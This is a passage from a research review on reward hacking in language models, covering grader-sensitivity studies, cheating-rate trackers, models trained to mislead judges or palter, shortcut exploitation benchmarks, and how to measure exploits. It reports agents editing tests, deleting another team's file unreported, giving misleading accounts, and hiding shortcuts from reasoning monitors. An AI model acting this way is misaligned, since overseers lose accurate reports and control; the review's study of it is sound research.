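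Højmark and colleagues found a similar but less uniform trend in 14 coding evaluations, using preferences with no moral content, such as double or single quotation marks. Later versions of o3 were more likely to follow the style that the documents attributed to the grader. When the documents described conflicting preferences of two parties other than the grader, the model's sensitivity stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to documents of every kind.

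Training a model specifically to cheat had an even larger effect. Opposite beliefs about the grader changed the behaviour of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average, and changed the behaviour of a version trained to exploit its tests by 86 points.

These results concern what a model would do if its grader rewarded something else, so they don't show how often o3 exploited real tasks or whether its task success suffered. Reward-seeking reduces task success when the grader is wrong and the model detects the error, but not when the grader is right. If fixing the bug is the only way to get a good grade, a model that seeks one will fix it, and may work harder at it than a model that doesn't. In the promise experiment, the behaviour that the team considered an alignment failure was the one that completed the task.

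Two models in Thaman's benchmark allow a rough comparison of exploitation and success. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training, but V3 then learned mainly by imitating examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero exploited in 13.9 percent of runs, compared with 0.6 percent for V3, and its success rate was 3.4 percentage points higher. With about 275 runs per model, chance could easily explain the difference in success but not the difference in exploitation.

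Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have come with much more exploitation and no visible loss of success. But the two models differ in everything that happened after their initial training, so we can't attribute the whole difference to reinforcement learning. Some of R1-Zero's correct answers may also have been copied. A model can also succeed without exploiting, since Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate in the benchmark and no detected exploits on the standard tasks.

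### How often current models exploit

Gray Swan's tracker gives rates for more recent models. Its page lists the four newest results, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, includes several others.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
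| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Exploitation rates differ by a factor of almost 80 between models released within months of each other, and range from 8 to 63 percent across three models from one developer. Capability alone evidently doesn't determine how often a model exploits its reward. Rogero reviewed the evidence up to September 2026 and found that more capable models exploit their rewards in more sophisticated ways, but found mixed results on whether they do so more often.

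A low cheating rate on one benchmark does not guarantee a low rate elsewhere. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate in the tracker, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on another benchmark, still in development, Fable cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus in about 30 percent. The post also reports that Fable cheated 34 percent of the time on one task, but 7 percent when the prompt included a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But if a model cheats less when it recognises a test, its measured rate will understate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

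AISI found that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. Cheating rates alone do not show whether an agent completed its task, and in some cases the agent does complete it, at someone else's expense. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the tracker's scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent freed the space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

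## Loss of truthfulness as a separate cost

A developer can lack an accurate account of the work even when the work gets done. In the shared-storage scenario, someone who checked only the free space would have thought the task succeeded and never learned of the deleted file. If the o3 agent that copied its list of request IDs had then written that it had searched the log, its report would have been false even though the list was just as correct.

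How a falsehood relates to task success depends on the exploit. If the model edits a test file and hides the edit, the falsehood is in its report and doesn't change whether the program works. But if a person scores an answer by reading it, misleading that person can itself be the exploit. A wrong answer is still a failed attempt even if it fools that person. In this case, truthfulness can fall without task success also falling only if the number of right answers holds steady while the wrong ones become more misleading.

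### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this pattern with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In question answering, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In programming, it wrote Python solutions to problems with an average of 34 tests each.

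For question answering, the team tried two reward models. One predicted how people had judged answers and arguments on this task, and the other predicted the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests. The team chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

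The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew which version of the model had produced an output.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
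|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column gives the judges' false positive rate, which rose by 24.1 points for questions with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points for programming. Wen and colleagues calculated it only from problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the increase. The judges had not become careless either, since readers used their full three minutes with both versions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

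The starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed its errors. The trained model argued more consistently, and although both models invented evidence, the trained model's was more believable. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, so the judges relied on their own tests, which those programs often passed. In one published example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The starting model's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set but often failed the judge's first test.

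Training on the faulty reward did not lower task success relative to the starting policy, but it made wrong answers harder to detect. Models the team trained on actual correctness gave more right answers than those trained on the faulty reward, and misled the judges far less often when wrong.

The experiment measured how convincing the wrong answers were. It did not count false statements or establish whether the model represented its answers as wrong, so it is weaker evidence about honesty. The team also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on these models. The trained models may not have represented their errors as errors, or the probe may have failed to detect that they did.

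These were small models from 2023, and judges with more time might have caught more mistakes. Later studies have found related behaviour in other settings. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews studies in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100 percent of the time and took either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective the user presented. It also cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that optimising for human raters' preference for agreeable answers sometimes made models less truthful.

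### Claims that stop following beliefs

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested honesty more directly by comparing a model's claims with its beliefs. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. The team's Bullshit Index is

1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q)).

The team estimates the model's belief in a statement by asking it a multiple-choice question about the statement and recording the probability it gives to "true". In the formula, μ₁ is the average of these probabilities over the statements the model claims are true, and μ₀ is the average over those it claims are false. The standard deviation of the probabilities over all statements is σ, and q is the share the model claims are true.

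Suppose a model gives five statements a probability of 0.9 and five others a probability of 0.1. If it asserts only the first five, r is 0.8 / 0.4 × 0.5, or 1, and the index is 0. If it also asserts four of the statements it thinks are probably false, r falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. The index measures indifference to the truth, so a model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0. Its r would be −1, so the sign of r is needed to tell systematic lying from sincerity.

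In the main experiment, a simulated shopping assistant served a customer who wanted a particular feature. The assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that the product lacked it, or no information either way. Liang and colleagues compared models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. For Llama-3-8B, the share of replies claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows:

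| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 after training, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. According to Liang and colleagues, the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, though not much more confused about them. This resembles the programming model that recognised its exploits as wrong solutions and submitted them anyway. However, the evidence depends on the multiple-choice answers being a good measure of belief, and those answers might differ from how a model represents the facts while talking to a customer.

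In this experiment, truthfulness was also part of the task. The three situations were equally common, so the results imply that the share of replies describing the product's feature correctly fell from about 71 to 44 percent. Meanwhile, the share of replies that customers gave the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 percent.

Counting only false statements would have missed some of the harm. *Paltering* means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Before training, a paltering reply was associated with a loss of 0.49 on the study's scale for the quality of customers' decisions. After training, the loss was 0.89, larger than for any other misleading behavior the team measured.

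### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models of about 8 billion parameters each to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message. The models then learned to imitate the winning versions. In one variant, they also learned to predict the audience's comments.

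The headline results pair each gain in popularity with a rise in undesirable behaviour:

- Sales rose 6.3 percent, with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing.
- Vote share rose 4.9 percent, with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric.
- Social media engagement rose 7.5 percent, with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

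The gains are percentage points above an even split in direct contests with the untrained model, so "6.3 percent" means the trained model won 56.3 percent of the time. The increases in bad behaviour are relative to the starting rates, some of which were very low. The sales and election pairs combine results from different training runs, whereas the table pairs each gain with the change in falsehood from the same run. GPT-4o judged whether a message was false or misleading.

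| Task | Model | Training | Gain (points) | False or misleading messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | Winners only | +6.3 | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Winners and comments | +5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | Winners only | +0.1 | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Elections | Llama | Winners and comments | +4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | Winners only | +2.4 | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | Winners and comments | +7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
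| Social media | Llama | Winners and comments | +2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing is a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. With 1,024 test products, that is about 27 misleading pitches instead of 23, a difference that chance could easily produce. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. One of its posts raised the death toll of a bombing to 80, from the 78 in the news article. Llama's posts, however, became more popular while containing less disinformation. Competing for an audience therefore often made these models less truthful, but not always.

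Some of the gains carried over to real people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent.

The audience's choice is both the training signal and the measure of success, so the study has no independent check of the task. A seller who cares only about sales could conclude that task success rose while truthfulness fell. For a shop that wants customers to know what they are buying, a pitch with an invented silicone case is a failure, and only the proxy has improved.

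### False accounts of real work

A model may give a misleading account of how it got a result even when a program checks that result and the model has no need to convince anyone that its work is sound. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks that contain optional shortcuts. Two automated judges agreed that 681 runs involved reward hacking, and a third language model then classified what the agents had written during those runs.

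In 291 runs, or 42.7 percent, the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. In another 113, it explicitly questioned whether its method was valid. Most of the remaining runs mentioned only general concerns, such as whether the result would hold on new data.

Not all of the 291 runs involve concealment. An agent that writes "this column predicts the answer almost perfectly, so I used it" has disclosed the shortcut, and a careful reader could object. Its account is misleading because it suggests that the result shows a good predictive model. An agent may also believe the shortcut is legitimate, in which case its account is inaccurate but honest.

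Learning to exploit rewards might also make a model less honest in other situations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking and compared it with a version trained without them. They tested both versions for deception about tools, sabotage of oversight and invention of facts the model could not know, and reported that training on the hacking examples caused some misaligned behaviour. Because the training used a set of such examples, the result does not show how often ordinary training with an occasional loophole would have the same effect.

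A developer could try to train models to admit their shortcuts, but the result would depend on the details of the reward. Suppose a programming model earns 1 point when its tests pass, but loses the point if it admits in its note that it edited them. Editing the tests then earns 1 with a false note and 0 with an honest one, so training favours concealment. Now suppose the note never affects the reward for the tests, and the model earns a further 0.2 points if the note matches the record of its commands. Editing the tests then earns 1.2 with an honest note and 1 with a false one.

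Under this second scheme, the model could keep exploiting its tests in every attempt while its notes became completely accurate. The developer would know which results to discard, but no more bugs would get fixed. The scheme also needs a reliable way to check the notes. Without one, the reward for honesty would be another proxy that a model could exploit.

### Scores that reward guessing

A score can favour false statements even if nobody believes them. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, and a model that admits it doesn't know has none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that under this kind of scoring, declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. Of the ten popular benchmarks the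 paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article published alongside the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers as gpt-5-thinking-mini. Deducting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the order. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for o4-mini. The two models differ in many ways, so the table shows which behaviour scores higher, but not what caused it.

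Guessing exploits a scoring rule that gives a lucky guess the same credit as a known answer, and an admission of ignorance the same credit as an error. It also raises task success if the task is to get as many answers right as possible. But it harms readers who cannot tell which answers are guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3 percent of wrong answers contained no hedge. Unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.0 percent for hedged ones. When a question left out what it was referring to, models that answered anyway stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context only 5.7 percent of the time.

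Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. At 80 percent confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, which is better than the 0 for declining. At 70 percent, it is −0.2, so the model should decline.

A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested how the scoring affects a simple method for reducing false answers. The model answers each question twice and declines if the answers disagree. The experiment covered Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

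| Model | Accuracy, without → with the method | Score with a 1-point penalty, without → with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

A developer would reject the method for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but would adopt it if they counted errors. Stating the scoring rule in the prompt removed this conflict. The models could then guess when there was no penalty and decline when there was one, and the method improved the score in every case. But they still guessed too often. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, which is worse than if they had never answered.

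These experiments changed prompts and scores, not the models' training. They show that accuracy-only scoring favours a model that guesses, but they don't show how much guessing results when developers train a model on that score.

### Training that removes "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement learning to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This kind of training improves mathematical reasoning, but in some cases it reduced the rate at which models refused unanswerable problems by more than 80 percent.

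The refusal rates were low to begin with. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30 percent of the time before training and 8 percent afterwards. The other three models ended at 0 or 1 percent. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer.

This could happen even if the checker made no mistakes. Every training problem had an answer, so the models were sometimes rewarded for trying but never for declining. They learned to attempt an answer and kept doing so on problems that had none. In one example, a number is missing from a list of consecutive integers, and the problem no longer contains enough information to identify it. The trained model assumed that the list had 18 integers and confidently answered 37.

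Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. OpenAI's o3-mini had created these versions, for example by deleting a necessary number. The table compares training with and without them.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
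|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

This is strong evidence that the loss is avoidable. For the three larger models, refusals rose far above Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's original 30 percent on the word problems, and the behavior carried over from mathematics to factual questions. Accuracy fell by at most 5 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. It fell by up to 10 points on the AMC 2023 competition, but that test has only 40 questions. Some of the lost accuracy may come from models declining problems they could have solved, rather than from a loss of mathematical ability.

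The smallest model hardly changed when 10 percent of its training problems were unanswerable. At 30 percent, it learned to refuse them about 90 percent of the time and kept its accuracy on solvable problems. Some of the other models did worse when too many unanswerable problems were added. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55 to 45 percent when half of the training problems were unanswerable.

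Suppose the model assigns probability w to a problem being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability s if an answer exists. Under this reward, trying earns (1 − w)s on average and declining earns w, so declining is better when w is greater than s/(1 + s). For a problem that the model would solve half the time, the threshold is one third. In ordinary training w is always zero, so declining never earns any reward.

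However, "I don't know" still earns nothing on a problem that has an answer, even if the model has almost no chance of finding it. The added problems therefore encourage a model to notice missing information but don't discourage it from guessing when a question is too hard. Penalties for wrong answers address that kind of guessing.

### Newer models

The same weakness appears in some newer reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning models from six families with ordinary instruction-following versions. Even with a prompt warning that information might be missing, the reasoning models were worse at declining unanswerable questions than at solving answerable ones, while the ordinary versions were generally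 better at declining.

The team attributes the difference to training for reasoning. The paired models can also differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison is less conclusive than Shi and colleagues' tests of the same models before and after training. On unanswerable questions, the models needed at most about the first quarter of their written reasoning to identify what was missing, but then they carried on. They often seemed able to recognise the problem but failed to act on it.

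Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore designed a reward that scores the final answer and penalises reasoning that continues after the model has determined whether any information is missing. They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of about 60 percent unanswerable and 40 percent answerable questions. The models got better at declining unanswerable questions, by 14.7 percent on average. Their reasoning became 44 percent shorter, and they kept their ability to answer the answerable questions.

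Larger commercial models can do well on questions about what they cannot know. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against a simulated world whose facts are fully known. On its questions about uncertainty, GPT-5.5 hallucinated in at most 0.8 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in at most 1.3 percent, at every reasoning level tested. Both made far more mistakes about cause and effect, roughly 20 to 27 percent of the time, and Sonnet made the fewest with reasoning turned off.

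## How to measure the three effects separately

Many experiments so far leave a question open because they lack one measurement. Wu and Tang tested their models with locked tests but did not report the starting models' scores, so what looks like lost ability could be a failure to improve. Thaman scored correctness and exploitation separately, but the published totals don't show how many exploitative runs were correct. A single experiment could answer the questions about task success, ability and truthfulness by making four kinds of measurement on the same models.

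### The smallest design that works

Researchers have to record three things for each attempt: its proxy reward, the result of an independent check of the task, and whether it used an exploit. Without the independent check, we would mistake a higher score for better work. The exploit label lets us tell exploits from ordinary mistakes that happen to pass, like the wrong programs in Zhang's study of leaky test suites. Totals aren't enough, because we couldn't tell from them whether the exploited attempts were the ones that failed.

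The starting policy and a control trained on a clean reward need to be scored on the same measures as the exploiting model. Without the starting policy's scores, a model that improved less than the control looks as if training damaged it. A control is also needed because ordinary improvement can hide the damage. It should differ from the exploiting model only in the reward, as in CHERRL, and each needs several runs because results vary between runs of the same training recipe.

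All three models then repeat the tasks with the exploit removed, to show whether a model has lost an ability or only stopped using it. The retest includes the baselines because removing an exploit can make the tasks harder to solve legitimately, as the stricter formatting rules in Thaman's hardened benchmark may have done.

Finally, the researchers score the model's report of its work twice, against the record of what happened and against what the model represents as true. Otherwise they might mistake a false report for failed work, or an honest error for a lie.

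### A worked example

Suppose a team trains two versions of a programming model and gives each 1,000 new bug reports. The proxy-trained version could edit its tests during training, and the clean control could not. After each attempt, the model writes a note saying whether it fixed the bug. In a separate session, the team shows the model the finished code and asks, in neutral terms, whether the code fixes the bug. All the figures are invented.

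| | Starting model | Clean control | Proxy-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 50% | 65% | 88% |
| Attempt uses an exploit | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Bug is fixed | 50% | 65% | 52% |
| Bug is fixed, tests locked | 50% | 65% | 63% |
| Model judges its code correctly | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| Note matches the model's judgement | 98% | 98% | 68% |
| Note is accurate | 88% | 90% | 60% |

With 1,000 attempts per model, chance alone could produce a difference of about four percentage points. The proxy-trained model is therefore about as good at fixing bugs as it was before training, and clearly worse than the control. Because its tests were editable, it missed 13 of the 15 points it could have gained.

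To find out what caused the 13-point drop, the team can group the bugs by what the proxy-trained model did and count how many each model fixed in each group.

| Proxy-trained model's attempt | Bugs | Starting model | Clean control | Proxy-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used an exploit | 400 | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| Did not | 600 | 400 | 490 | 480 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 650 | 520 |

Compared with the control, the proxy-trained model fixed 120 fewer of the bugs where it used an exploit and only 10 fewer of the others. Nearly all of the shortfall therefore comes from exploits replacing fixes. Compared with the starting model, it fixed 60 fewer of the bugs where it used an exploit but 80 more of the others, so its total rose by 20.

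When the team locks the tests, the proxy-trained model fixes 63 percent of the bugs, almost as many as the control. The model has kept its ability to fix bugs, and the developer could recover most of the lost success by locking the tests, without retraining. A score of 45 percent would have been evidence of lost ability, provided the model had stopped trying to edit the tests.

The model judges its code as well as the control does, but its notes became much less accurate, so it has become less honest. If it had instead judged only 62 percent of its code correctly, and its notes had matched those judgements 98 percent of the time, the notes could have been just as inaccurate. But the cause would have been poor judgement, and training the model to be more honest would hardly have helped.

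### Separating honesty from accuracy

The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues released in 2025, also measures accuracy by comparing a model's beliefs with the facts, and honesty by comparing its statements with its beliefs. A benchmark that compared only statements with facts would give the same score to a well-informed liar and a sincere but ignorant model. Asking for the belief several times shows whether the model has a stable one. If its answers to neutral prompts contradict each other, a false statement is poor evidence of a lie.

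Applying this method to a model's own work is harder. In a new session, the model may notice a flaw that it missed while writing the code, and the team would wrongly count its earlier note as dishonest. A model that hides its exploits might also lie when asked the neutral question. The rate of lying can also fall because a model says less. If the programming model stopped writing notes, it would tell no lies, but the developer would know even less about its work. The results therefore also need to include the share of attempts in which the model makes a clear statement.

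### Labelling exploits

Hidden tests are the simplest way to look for exploits. A solution that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones has not solved the task. However, an accidental bug can produce the same result, and hidden tests miss an agent that edits its tests and also writes a correct program. The tests also have to stay hidden. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

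Logs of an agent's commands show what it did regardless of the result, so they can reveal exploits even when the final work is correct. They work well for distinct actions, such as opening a forbidden file. They are much less useful when an agent flatters its judge, because the exploit is in the wording of the answer. Fixed rules for checking the logs find only the exploits that someone anticipated.

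#### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting the shortcut themselves. *BAITBENCH* does this in the data for three machine-learning tasks, each with 50 numerical features per row. The agent repeatedly edits a program and scores it on a public test set. The researchers later score the final program on a held-out set that lacks the shortcut.

In the first task, the training and public test data contain rows from the same entities, such as users or devices. About 40 percent of the variation in the target comes from the features, 40 percent from a fixed offset for each entity, and 20 percent from noise. A program that uses only the features can explain at most 40 percent of the variation. One that also looks up each entity's past values can explain close to 80 percent on the public set, but the held-out set has new entities, so the lookup doesn't help there.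 The second task hides near-copies of the test rows in the training data. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so any accuracy reliably above 50 percent comes from fitting the public labels.

Seven agents each ran on 180 tasks, and two model judges classified the final programs. On average, the judges classified 57.1 percent of runs as reward hacking, from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's low rate partly reflects a lack of effort, since more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. By task, the rates were 82.5 percent for the entity task, 72.5 percent for the near-copies and 16.3 percent for the coin flips.

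The difference between public and held-out scores supports these labels. On the two prediction tasks, the median increase in error from public to held-out data was 1.005 for runs that the judges called hacking and 0.012 for the rest. A small increase is weak evidence of hacking, because 72 percent of the runs without hacking also did slightly worse on the held-out data. The judges had also seen the held-out scores, so the agreement between their labels and the score differences is not independent confirmation.

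A planted shortcut shows what the agent used, but not always whether using it was wrong. The standard instructions were to minimize error on the public test, and they did not mention overlapping entities. Someone who wants predictions for existing customers would be right to use those customers' histories. The researchers therefore added an explicit rule against such shortcuts to half of the runs, and the hacking rate fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent.

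The rule had more effect on what the agents wrote than on what they did. In 238 matched pairs of runs, the agent exploited the shortcut both with and without the rule. With the rule, the share of these agents that presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5 to 36.6 percent, and the share that called it invalid rose from 9.7 to 26.5 percent. An evaluation that scored only the reports would have overestimated how much the rule changed the work, because many agents described the same exploit more candidly.

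Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, removed the need for a judge by adding a simulated file system to existing text games and having the program that runs it record every use of a planted exploit. An agent could open a file with the solution, use a bug in the game's code, read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what its opponent saw. In their version of the word game Wordle, the bug used letters from the secret word to complete any guess that was too short.

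The team tested 12 models on 21 games, in sequences of three games each. On average, a model used an exploit at least once in 17.2 percent of sequences. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, 8.5 percent, and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest, 28.5 percent. Models used the bugs in 34.8 percent of the sequences that offered them, but inserted text for their opponents in only 3.8 percent.

These labels are exact about what the agent did but less certain about what it intended. Opening the solution file counts as an exploit even if the agent was only exploring, and the standard prompt gave the agent access to the files without forbidding it to read them. The exploit rate also depends on how easy the exploit is to find. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the solution file every time when the prompt gave its location, but never when they had to look for it. Rates from planted exploits are therefore useful for comparing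 models under the same conditions, but they don't show how often a model exploits its ordinary tasks.

Roth and colleagues also report a *hack-free win rate*, the share of games a model won among those in which it used no exploit. They describe it as a measure of the ability to win without hacking, but it excludes the games the model chose to exploit. Suppose a model wins six easy games honestly and uses an exploit in four hard games that it could not win otherwise. Its hack-free win rate is 100 percent. Running all ten games without the planted exploits would give the correct figure, 60 percent.

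#### Model judges

A language model can read the whole record of a run and recognise exploits that no rule describes. In *BAITBENCH*, the two judges agreed on 93.6 percent of 1,258 runs, and a third judge from a different model family gave a similar overall rate. But among 23 runs on which the two judges agreed and a person gave a clear verdict, the person disagreed with them on five. The researchers had chosen difficult cases, so the error rate over all runs is probably lower.

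Model judges also rely heavily on what the agent writes. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) discusses results from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of exploits in command-line tasks. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest runs, judges caught 44 percent of exploits when they saw only the agent's commands and the results of those commands, and 62 percent when they could also read its explanations. They caught 82 percent when they could also see the prompt that had told the agent to cheat, but that prompt largely reveals the answer.

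The small detector that Belenky and colleagues trained depended on the explanations even more. It caught 83 percent of exploits with the explanations and 9 percent without them. A version trained only on commands and results caught 23 percent.

Errors like these can spoil an analysis even when the overall rate looks right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs contain exploits, and a judge catches 44 percent of them while flagging 5 percent of the honest runs. It flags 44 exploits and 45 honest runs, or 8.9 percent of the total. That is close to the true rate of 10 percent, but half of the flagged runs are honest, so their success rate reveals little about whether exploits succeed. The team can correct the overall rate with the formula

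true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate),

which here gives (0.089 − 0.05) / (0.44 − 0.05), or 10 percent. The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the model under test, and it can't identify which labels are wrong.

### Why a model's own reasoning is not enough

Counting the exploits a model openly describes in its written reasoning can badly mismeasure the exploit rate, because the model may take others without mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

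A developer who counted only what appeared in the reasoning would have reported a large improvement, but part of it was only a change in what the model wrote. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Reasoning can also be incomplete without such a penalty. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that models often cheated without any reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to reason before each action, and rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating. Asking the models afterwards was not reliable either. They did not always acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of them may have misunderstood the rules, so this does not prove that they were lying.

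AISI used a model to monitor reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. For its published capability results, people also review the records. Written reasoning can lead reviewers to an exploit, but a lack of suspicious reasoning is only weak evidence that a run contained no exploit.

### How to count exploited runs

After labeling the exploits, evaluators still have to decide how to count them. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR runs each task six times and flags possible exploits using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Several people then review the flagged runs.

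METR's standard method counts exploited runs as failures. METR also published results using alternative counting methods for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its usual agent software.

| Exploited runs count as | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
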